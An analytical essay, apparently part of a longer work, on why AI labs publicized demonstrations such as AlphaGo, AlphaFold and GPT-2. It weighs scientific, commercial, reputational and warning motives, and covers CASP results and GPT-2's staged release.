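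Playing all five games was also useful. AlphaGo had already won the match when it lost the fourth game, and that loss exposed a weakness for the researchers to study, which they might otherwise have missed.

The prize money had some scientific value, since an opponent who does not try hard is a poor test. But Lee was defending his reputation in front of his country and would surely have tried hard for much less than $1 million. The hotel, the celebrity comments and Schmidt's speech had no bearing on how well AlphaGo played. *Nature* had published the result of AlphaGo's earlier match against Fan Hui, which took place in an office without an audience.

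DeepMind can reply that a public match prevents doubts about the result. Its win over Fan Hui had left some doubts. Kang Dongyoon, a Korean professional, mentioned people who thought Fan was too weak to reveal AlphaGo's true level, though he disagreed. The planning notes for Seoul also include the question of whether DeepMind had chosen rules that favored AlphaGo. Because DeepMind named the opponent, dates and rules in advance, it could not hide a defeat, as it could have in a private match with Lee. The livestream let experts examine each move as it happened, but it could not settle whether the match conditions were fair.

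This is a good reason to announce a match and show it live, but it does not explain the scale of the event. A single camera and a published record of the moves would have answered the same doubts.

The secrecy before publication is easier to justify on scientific grounds, since journals commonly expect authors to keep results out of the news until the paper appears. But DeepMind did not need to announce the match with Lee on the same day for the paper's sake. Doing so made the paper bigger news and gave reporters six weeks to build interest in the match.

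### The match with Ke Jie

By the spring of 2017, DeepMind had less to learn from playing a champion. An improved AlphaGo had already beaten several of the world's best players, including Ke Jie, in 60 online games. Those games required no hotel, prize or press conference, though they attracted attention once professionals noticed that an unknown player called Master kept winning. According to The World of Chinese, the version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul would have needed a three-stone head start to make an even game against the version that then went to Wuzhen.

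Gu Li, a former world number one, gave Ke a 10% chance of winning even one of the three games. Ke lost all three. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but the game was less close than the score suggested because AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning rather than its lead. Ke did better in the second game, and Hassabis tweeted that Ke had pushed AlphaGo "right to the limit". Nie Weiping, a former champion, declared the third game over after 38 moves.

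DeepMind could learn little from a 3–0 result that an expert had already considered 90% likely. Lee's fourth game had exposed a weakness, and long, formal games against Ke might still have exposed one that the online games had missed. However, *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) emphasized what human players could learn from the program. DeepMind had professionals play in partnership with AlphaGo at the summit, and it published 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself. It could have released those games without challenging Ke. Hassabis and Silver also called the week "the highest possible pinnacle" for AlphaGo as a competitive program and retired it from matches.

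Google may have had commercial reasons to hold the event in China. It had moved its search service out of the mainland in 2010, and a friendly event built around a Chinese game might have improved its standing there. Hassabis and Silver mentioned only that Go came from China, and there is no direct evidence of what Google's executives hoped to gain.

DeepMind may have lost more than it gained from its Go match against Ke Jie. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, because he thinks it set off a rush by Beijing to catch up in AI. He may be exaggerating the effect of one match, since AI was already part of China's national strategy. But if he is even partly right, DeepMind risked encouraging a powerful new competitor for an event with little scientific value, even though Hassabis hoped that a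 single team would build AGI.

### AlphaZero and AlphaStar

DeepMind's next big advance, AlphaZero, involved no human opponent. In Seoul, Hassabis had told Byford that his team would try to train a Go program without human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, started with only the rules and learned entirely by self-play. According to Whipple, Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Blue, asked Hassabis what would happen if DeepMind tried its Go program on chess. Hassabis later said that AlphaZero could start playing chess at random in the morning, be better than any human by tea, and be the strongest player ever by dinner.

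Computers had been beating world chess champions since 1997, so a match against one would have proved little. DeepMind worked on chess anyway, which supports its claim that it wanted general methods and not just victories over famous players. But it did not avoid publicity. Whipple visited a few days before DeepMind published its full paper on AlphaZero in December 2018, and found a grandmaster in the office using the program to analyze the world championship games then under way in London.

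In January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, which had beaten two professionals at the video game StarCraft II. The program learned first from recordings of human games and then by self-play. StarCraft hides much of the map from each player, while Go players can see the whole board. Hassabis had also mentioned StarCraft in 2016 as a game that people still played far better than computers. DeepMind therefore had a better scientific reason for testing AlphaStar against professionals than for its Go match against Ke Jie.

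## AlphaFold and the promise of beneficial science

AlphaFold was DeepMind's first big success at the kind of scientific problem it had hoped to tackle after AlphaGo. It also supports the most favorable explanation of why a lab would publicize its work. A lab that hopes to build AGI needs the public and governments to tolerate a long and possibly dangerous project, and they may be more willing to if they see useful results along the way. On this view, the trust gained by publicizing those results is worth some risk of encouraging rivals.

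DeepMind's leaders described AlphaFold as beneficial science. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the post that announced the result, the company wrote that it was starting to realize a hope it had held since its founding, and that it was more confident that AI would become "one of humanity's most useful tools". Hassabis called AlphaFold "the most significant thing we've done, in terms of real-world impact", as quoted in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. But a company would say such things about a triumph whatever its motives, so how DeepMind tested AlphaFold and what it gave away are more useful evidence.

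### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape is much harder, and usually involves firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at around $100,000 or more per structure, and the time at months to years. By late 2020 biologists had about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 structures.

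The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in his 1972 Nobel Prize speech that a protein's amino acid sequence alone should determine its shape. If so, a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence. But it cannot try every possibility, because a typical protein could fold in roughly 10<sup>300</sup> ways.

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, first looked up the sequences of related proteins, many of them from other species. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so these sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. Its neural network went back and forth between the sequences and its current estimate of the protein's shape, improving the estimate each time. It also estimated how reliable each part of the predicted shape was. DeepMind had trained it on the 170,000 known structures.

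### The blind test

John Moult, a computational biologist, co-founded CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994 because prediction methods that looked good in published papers tended to fail when other scientists tried them. Every two years, the organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories are about to measure, or have measured but not yet published. They send out only the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to predict the shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing which team made each prediction. DeepMind entered as "group 427", though one assessor, Andrei Lupas, said most people had guessed who it was from the accuracy of its predictions.

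CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the percentage of amino acids predicted to within a given distance of their correct positions, averaged over four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms. (An angstrom is a tenth of a nanometer, a little less than the width of an atom.) If 70% are within 1 angstrom, 90% within 2 and all within 4, the score is 90. A random prediction gets about 20, and one with roughly the right overall shape gets about 50. Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory methods, which make small errors of their own.

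At CASP14, in November 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. On moderately difficult proteins it scored around 90, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had also competed, counted 88 of 97 targets on which it did best. The first AlphaFold had won in 2018 by doing best on about a third. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, found only four targets on which another group scored higher than AlphaFold 2. They also found that scores for the best models of the hardest proteins rose from a little over 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020.

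In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) wrote that he had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s. His praise is more credible than most because he thought AlphaFold 2 had made parts of his own research obsolete.

### Was the problem solved?

DeepMind's headline called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", and the post correctly said that CASP's organizers had recognized it as one. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), a press release timed for the same day, quotes the organizer Andriy Kryshtafovych as saying that the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". Moult told *Nature* that it was solved "in some sense".

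Journalists were less careful about the qualifications. MIT Technology Review's headline, *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), had none, although the BBC kept the word "largely". DeepMind also released a video, which the newsletter Dynamically Typed called "slick". Even Sutskever, at OpenAI, praised the result.

Two days after the announcement, the structural biologist Stephen Curry objected on the blog site Occam's Typewriter (2020) that only two-thirds of the predictions were as good as laboratory structures, and that AlphaFold could not yet reliably handle proteins that work as parts of larger complexes. He added that designing a drug requires knowing where atoms are to within about 0.3 angstroms, while AlphaFold's average error was 1.6. That figure covers only the backbone of the chain. By AlQuraishi's numbers, the typical error was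 2.1 angstroms with the side branches included, so Curry, if anything, understated the problem for drug design.

AlQuraishi defended the word "solution" but partly wished nobody had used it. By it he meant that AlphaFold 2 could reliably predict the shape of an ordinary single protein, given a list of related sequences. He thought that complexes and most other remaining cases had become engineering problems, which might take a lot of work but no longer needed a new idea. The question that gave the field its name, how a protein chain physically folds, was still open.

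DeepMind's claim was fair for the problem that CASP tests. But a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that new medicines would soon follow, and DeepMind did not discourage this in its post, which mentioned drug design several times.

### What DeepMind shared, and when

| Date | What DeepMind released |
|---|---|
| November–December 2020 | Results, a short talk at CASP and a diagram of the system |
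| July 15, 2021 | A full paper in *Nature*, with the code |
| July 22, 2021 | A free database of 350,000 predicted structures, covering nearly all human proteins |
| July 2022 | Predictions for more than 200 million proteins |
| May 2024 | A paper on AlphaFold 3 and a website for using it, without the code |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's code, for non-commercial use |

DeepMind received publicity for AlphaFold seven months before biologists could use it. This seems to weaken the mission explanation, though DeepMind had little choice about when to announce, since CASP publishes its results on a fixed date. It had more choice about how much to explain. In 2018 its researchers had given enough detail for other groups to reproduce their results. AlQuraishi complained that this time their presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", and he warned that they were using up the field's goodwill.

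Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, without waiting for DeepMind to publish its method. They drew partly on ideas from DeepMind's half-hour talk. GeekWire quoted Baker as saying, "Our work is really based on their advances." RoseTTAFold, released in June 2021, was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but anyone could submit a sequence on a website and get a prediction back. *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper on the same day that *Nature* published DeepMind's.

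RoseTTAFold may have led DeepMind to share its work sooner or more freely, but DeepMind had already said in November that it was writing a paper and looking for ways to give people access. It eventually let even companies use the code for free.

The episode also shows that a public demonstration can help competitors even if the lab releases no code. AlQuraishi said that everybody now knew a solution was possible, which nobody had known before. With that knowledge and a few hints, a university laboratory came close to DeepMind's result in about half a year. This was plainly good for biology, but if a lab demonstrated something close to AGI, the same process would shrink the lead that Bostrom thought a careful developer might need.

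DeepMind became less open once it had more to sell. In 2021 its parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs using AlphaFold. Isomorphic helped develop AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including potential drugs. DeepMind withheld that version's code for six months, and companies still aren't allowed to use it. The obvious explanation is commercial interest, which suggests that DeepMind found it easier to give away its earlier work because the shapes of single proteins were worth less to a drug company.

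### How much good it has done

Even so, DeepMind gave away a great deal. The database it runs with a European research institute now holds more than 260 million predictions, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, and its license allows commercial use. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3 million users in more than 190 countries, a million of them in poorer countries.

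The two best attempts to measure AlphaFold's benefit, as distinct from its use, give a mixed picture. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new laboratory structures at a rate 45–49% above the structural biology baseline, and that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to it. DeepMind called the analysis independent. Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, acknowledges DeepMind's support but says it kept full control of the methodology.

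Hill and Stein's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (NBER, 2026) compares proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did, since the predictions added little to what biologists knew about the second group. Basic research on the first group rose by 16 to 25% relative to the second, and by more than 35% by 2024. The paper found no increase in early drug experiments on those proteins, but the data are noisy and exclude work that companies keep private.

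They also found that the total number of structures laboratories produced had barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of nearly half among AlphaFold's users. Perhaps the scientists who adopted it were already becoming more productive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to guard against this, but matching cannot rule it out. AlphaFold has clearly helped basic biology, but Lupas's 2020 prediction that it would "change medicine" has yet to come true.

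### Was AlphaFold different from the games?

DeepMind organized its Go matches and chose its opponents, but at CASP other people chose the proteins and judged the results. Moult thinks this is what attracted DeepMind. He said in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) that DeepMind wanted a problem with a clear test of success, so that it could "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves" that it had succeeded.

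AlQuraishi was less charitable. He wrote that DeepMind "cares about making a splash" and that it put its large resources into projects it could promote heavily in the media, from Go to AlphaFold. These views are compatible, because a contest with a public ranking is useful both to scientists who want an honest answer and to publicists.

AlphaFold probably also did less to encourage a race to AGI than the other showcases. It only predicts protein structures, and DeepMind trained it in a few weeks on what the company called a relatively modest amount of computing power. A company trying to build a general system could see from AlphaFold that DeepMind had excellent researchers, but could learn little from it about how to catch up.

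AlphaFold was a specialized program, which weakens the argument that its benefits justified trust in DeepMind's larger project. Someone who opposes building AGI can cite it as a reason to build more specialized programs instead. It is also poor evidence about whether a more general system would be safe. DeepMind's best answer is that nobody else was likely to do the work so soon. AlQuraishi had criticized drug companies for not investing in structure prediction, and he thought universities were badly organized for it, because students come and go and researchers need individual credit. A company pursuing AGI had both the money and the patience. That is a good argument that DeepMind's existence was useful, though it does not show that the next steps toward AGI will bring similar benefits.

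AlphaFold also helped DeepMind's reputation. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the project, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, recognition that no game could have brought them. It also drew money into AI for biology. Isomorphic raised $600 million from outside investors in 2025. But some companies were already interested in the field, including Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent, which had both entered CASP14, so it is hard to say how much AlphaFold added. Competition in this field has mostly helped scientists so far. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports on an even larger open atlas of proteins, made with a rival program.

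The separation between beneficial science and the AGI race did not last at DeepMind. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes how the company broke up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to work based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science program, said its nine-year strategy of building each project around one grand scientific challenge had changed. Jumper had moved to a group trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic at AI coding. In June 2026 he announced he was leaving for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers went with him.

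## GPT-2 and demonstrations meant as warnings

DeepMind presented AlphaFold as evidence of how much good AI could do. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 with a warning that people could use it to do harm, and withheld the full version. One explanation is that OpenAI wanted to alert people to a danger while they still had time to prepare. If that is right, OpenAI sought publicity because of its fears about AI, whereas under most other explanations the labs sought it despite their fears.

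### Why a lab might warn people by showing them

Officials hear many predictions about technology and can't check most of them, so they may act only on what they have seen. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, had met this problem among his colleagues. He had helped develop some of the methods behind GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse for a while. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that the wider community recognized the danger only when OpenAI showed what was possible. If someone will soon build a dangerous system anyway, a lab can help everyone by demonstrating a weaker one first.

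Bostrom had mentioned that a lab might disclose its capabilities only to chosen audiences. That could work if a few agencies can deal with the danger by themselves. But if the danger is large amounts of convincing fake text, social media companies, newspapers and ordinary readers also need to know about it, and a lab cannot brief all of them privately.

Any lab can call its publicity a warning, however. A real warning should tell people who can act on it what they need to know. The lab should also accept some harm to its own interests by giving it. That is the best evidence that the lab meant what it said, because a warning that only benefits the lab is hard to tell from an advertisement. Some action should follow too, but officials can ignore a sincere warning, so a lack of action is weak evidence about the lab's motives.

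### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It used pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least three points from other users, on the theory that people had found those pages interesting. To write, GPT-2 calculates how likely each possible next word is, adds one of the likely ones to the text and repeats the process. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which was more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

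OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports GPT-2's results on standard tests it was not trained for. One test, LAMBADA, involves predicting the last word of a passage, which can be guessed only from the wider context. GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with a previous record of 59% and more than 95% for people. Its perplexity on the same passages, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, was 8.6, against a previous record of 99 and 1 or 2 for people. GPT-2 was far behind specialized systems on summarizing and translation.

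The writing samples impressed people more than the scores did. OpenAI gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists who had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report and made up a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz to explain the discovery. About half its attempts were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had picked the published samples by hand.

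### The discussion inside OpenAI

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field between 2019 and 2021, most of whom he gave pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, told him that staff had played with GPT-2 during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". People told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. He posted the results for his colleagues and noted which ones had come out on the first try. He thought this alarmed them much more.

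Cameron said OpenAI withheld the model partly because it feared misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". He expected AI to improve quickly, and thought that if labs did not start changing their publishing habits while the idea still seemed like "a big joke", they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would matter. "Robin", from OpenAI's policy team, also told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic.

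OpenAI was also watching Google. In January 2019 Google researchers published a post about a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting possible use. Cameron concluded that other labs were about to start talking about the technology and that Google would not draw attention to the risks. He recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this."

The people recalling this had been heavily criticized for the decision, so they had reason to make it sound thoughtful. But Cameron's remark about Google is believable because it does not flatter OpenAI. It means a rival's progress affected how OpenAI announced GPT-2, even though OpenAI was competing here over how people would discuss the technology as well as over who built it first.

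### The announcement

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published a blog post, a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. That version was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training data. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

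OpenAI called its decision to hold back the model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. It advised the public to be more skeptical of what they read online. It also thought governments should consider doing more to monitor AI's effects on society and measure how fast its capabilities were improving. OpenAI ended the post by saying that it was hiring.

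OpenAI had briefed a handful of journalists in advance, and some of them were able to try the model, which most researchers could not. This makes equal sense whether OpenAI mainly wanted to warn the public or to get headlines, but many researchers saw it as a bid for headlines.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Packt Hub collected some of the first reactions on Twitter. Mark Riedl, who studies computer-generated stories at Georgia Tech, called the announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI". He wrote that the work was good, that withholding the model made it look even better while preventing anyone from replicating it, and that OpenAI also got to talk about saving the world. The machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of hyping its model as if nobody had done anything like it before, when other groups were working on the same kind of model.

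The critics were right that GPT-2 contained no major new idea. Howard agreed that it was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, but thought his academic colleagues had missed why it mattered. Every layperson he had talked to was stunned by it. He also argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that something can be done, so a demonstration can matter a great deal even if its methods are old.

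Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in the Gradient article *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He accepted that OpenAI's decision created hype but regarded this as useful, and he put part of his argument under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He thought AI researchers could not regulate themselves, because some organization will eventually do anything that is profitable and legal. He therefore considered new laws necessary, and he argued that refusing to release the model would get more attention than promising to release it once the laws were better. He considered GPT-2 a good case to practice on because the stakes were fairly low.

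Shevlane explains that this dispute is so hard to settle because a lab that says its model is dangerous is also saying that the model can do something new, and researchers get credit for doing new things. OpenAI could hardly have given this warning without also promoting its own work.

The timing also helped the critics' case, because OpenAI was about to announce its capped-profit company and needed investors. Some people assumed that it had raised the alarm to attract them. GPT-2 very likely did help attract investors, since Microsoft's executives were more impressed by language models than by Dota. But this does not show that OpenAI made up its fears. Cameron described months of private worry before the announcement, and OpenAI could have shown investors the model without telling the press it was dangerous.

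OpenAI's decision also drew hostility from researchers, as OpenAI had expected. Cameron said that staff "weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". OpenAI wanted to hire these researchers, and many of them cared about open publication, so a lab mainly interested in recruiting would probably have released the model. The harm to OpenAI was limited, though, because it had no product at the time and so lost no sales by withholding GPT-2. The decision also kept a potentially valuable model out of competitors' hands.

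### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would release larger and larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, so that people could study the effects of each one before the next came out. Others did not always wait for OpenAI's next release. The table lists the main models of this kind that anyone could download.

| Date in 2019 | Who released it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
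| February 14 | OpenAI | 124 million |
| May | OpenAI | 355 million |
| August 20 | OpenAI | 774 million |
| August 22 | Two graduate students at Brown University | 1.5 billion |
| September | Salesforce | 1.6 billion |
| November 5 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |

On August 20, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, although OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. Two days later, the Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their replication. It generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the version OpenAI had just published. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's approach delayed the spread of a model like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months.

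Google gave several of these projects free computing. It rents out its own AI chips, and a researcher who has written code for one company's chips has a reason to keep using them. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth of computing and said they wasted most of it. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done the work for under $10,000. He said Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid news stories about "dangerous compute".

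Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, also had free computing from Google. He announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish his version unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him and described how people might misuse the model. This partly changed Leahy's mind, but he still intended to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that labs needed a habit of caution before they built something worse. This symbolic reason for holding back the model persuaded Leahy completely, and he gave up his plan at once. His version turned out to be much weaker than he had thought, so withholding it made little practical difference.

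Several companies also held back models. Hugging Face, which made a chatbot, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same out of respect for OpenAI, although it thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each declined to release at least one model in 2019 or early 2020, citing risks. Cameron believed that OpenAI had publicized the dangers enough to change how companies expected the press to react. Companies have other reasons to keep their models private, but AI21 at least named OpenAI's decision as the reason for its own.

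### What OpenAI found

OpenAI described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which it published with the full model. The company had watched online forums where people spread disinformation or organized harassment. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no sign that they were building anything dangerous. Their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention to GPT-2 had prompted these discussions, which means OpenAI's warning had also reached people who might do harm.

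OpenAI admitted that it could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It concluded that staged release mostly affected people with low or moderate skills and resources. Howard had made a similar point in February, estimating that training a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay this, but small groups that might work on defenses could not.

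The research partners found more cause for concern. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had people read news articles, some from the *New York Times* and others that GPT-2 had written from the opening of a real article. In one group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. In a later study, some readers noticed errors in GPT-2's stories but explained them away because the stories seemed plausible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing and found it soon produced text matching each ideology.

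OpenAI also built a program that could tell the full model's writing from human writing about 95% of the time. At that accuracy, a detector can flag more human posts than fake ones. Suppose a website gets a million posts a day and a language model wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind would catch 9,500 of the fakes, but it would also flag 49,500 human posts. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, which would reduce the false positives in this example to 990.

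These findings gave officials and companies much more information than the February post had. OpenAI could now say how convincing the text was, how often software could detect it, and who seemed interested in misusing it. OpenAI had also become less worried about immediate misuse. A company that only wanted to look important would have had little reason to report this, although doing so also helped OpenAI justify releasing the full model.

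The staged release gave most outside researchers little chance to help. OpenAI formally partnered with only four universities and institutes. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group the use of a demonstration but not a copy of the model. His group built its own model, Grover, to study how to detect machine-written propaganda. Readers trusted Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by people. Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study GPT-2 and built a copy because they could not get access. If OpenAI had shared the model with more researchers, fewer groups might have built copies, but one of those researchers might have leaked it.

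### What Clark now thinks

Clark, who later helped found OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reconsidered the GPT-2 decision after five years in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed as possible had happened, but mostly with much better models released much later, and that the effects had so far been milder than he had expected. The most disruptive use he could see was people filling the internet with low-quality writing to make money, which OpenAI had not predicted.

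He thought that OpenAI had erred partly by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when few organizations had comparable skills. In his view, misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. If he is right, OpenAI did more to spread misuse by releasing ChatGPT to the public in 2022 than it could have done by releasing GPT-2 in 2019.

Clark also criticized the evidence behind the warning. OpenAI had listed ways to misuse GPT-2 without doing an experiment on each one, which made it harder for others to trust its judgment. He made an exception for the research comparing fake news articles with real ones, which he thought had helped.

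He also suspected that people would have made fewer copies of GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because they would have been less eager to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account supports this. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", and that this made it more exciting to copy. But a full release in February would have given everyone the model itself at once. The benefit of fewer copies would mainly have been less racing, since each group that built one learned how to train large language models.

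The delay could not have lasted anyway. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets so much cheaper so fast.

His article is good evidence because he co-wrote the original post and was admitting to mistakes. But he was also arguing against strict AI regulation when he wrote it, and a story about exaggerated fears suited that argument. He still thought governments should track AI's capabilities and effects, an idea he had promoted for years, but he had forgotten that the GPT-2 post recommended it.

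That the post's recommendation to governments was forgotten suggests it was not mainly a warning to them. The recommendation took up two sentences and did not name an agency or explain how it should measure AI's capabilities. OpenAI was more concerned with influencing other AI labs, and it had some success. Several labs delayed releases, and the Partnership on AI began work on guidelines for publishing. GPT-2 achieved much less as a warning to officials, and Clark was still asking for more government monitoring in 2024.

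The announcement may also have helped rivals. OpenAI withheld the model but published scores for four sizes of it, which improved with size, and wrote that it expected further gains from more computing power and data. Zelikman noticed that performance did not seem to be leveling off. A well-funded competitor could train its own model, so the news that bigger models kept getting better was more useful to it than OpenAI's model would have been.

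### Other possible warnings before 2023

If Horvitz was right that OpenAI took up Dota because Musk wanted to alarm people, the match against Dendi was a warning too, but a poor one. The audience in the arena had come to watch video games. A bot that played one hero well could not show officials which dangers to expect or what to do about them, and OpenAI gave up nothing to make the point. Brockman's messages about the planning meeting a month earlier dealt with the opponent, the announcement, chips and money. Musk may have been pleased if the match frightened people, but other motives explain most of what Horvitz's guess would explain.

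OpenAI also spoke to officials directly about GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues mention discussions with policymakers in defense and intelligence, and a talk by Clark at the Global Engagement Center, a US government office that countered foreign propaganda. In June 2019 Clark testified to Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text. These were the right people to warn, and rivals could learn little from a private meeting. But OpenAI gave up almost nothing by holding the meetings, so they are weak evidence of its motives, and it is hard to trace any government decision to them.

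They do raise the question of whether OpenAI needed the publicity if it could talk to officials in private. OpenAI might reply that officials and members of Congress were willing to listen because they had seen the headlines. The testimony came four months after the announcement, which fits this reply, but Congress was also worried about faked videos at the time and might have wanted to hear from an AI lab anyway.

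A more informative warning came from outside the labs. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how well GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, could write disinformation. In one experiment, people read five short messages from GPT-3 arguing against sanctions on China, and the share who opposed sanctions doubled. Clark later wished OpenAI had done more experiments of this kind in 2019. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 by then, so it had more to lose from such a result than it had with GPT-2. But the Georgetown researchers chose the question and published the answer, so the study is better evidence of how to warn officials well than of why OpenAI showed off its models.

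In 2026 Anthropic faced the same accusation of marketing over its model Claude Mythos Preview, but this time outsiders had tested the model. In February 2019, a skeptic who wanted to check OpenAI's warning had only the smallest version of GPT-2 and some samples that OpenAI had chosen. Independent tests can show whether a model is as capable as its developer says, which makes a warning harder to dismiss as hype. The company's motive remains uncertain, though, because an accurate warning may also be good for business.

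## GPT-3 and the turn from announcement to product

OpenAI had nothing to sell when it announced GPT-2. In June 2020 it made the next version, GPT-3, its first commercial product, and from then on anyone who showed off the model was also advertising it. Wanting customers is an ordinary reason to seek attention, so it is harder to tell after 2020 whether OpenAI also had the other motives that people suggested for its earlier showcases.

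### What the GPT-3 paper showed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, presented GPT-3 in May 2020. Like GPT-2, it predicts the next word, but it has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. Shevlane cites an estimate that training it took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 770 for the Dota program that beat OG.

Researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often perform a new task from a few examples typed into its input, which is called few-shot learning. If a user typed an English phrase with its French translation, and then the English word "cheese", GPT-3 could respond with the French word. The table compares its scores with the best earlier results. In the table, "several examples" usually means between 10 and 100.

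| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 78.9% | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

These mixed results understate what GPT-3 could do, because researchers had trained most of the earlier systems specifically for the test.

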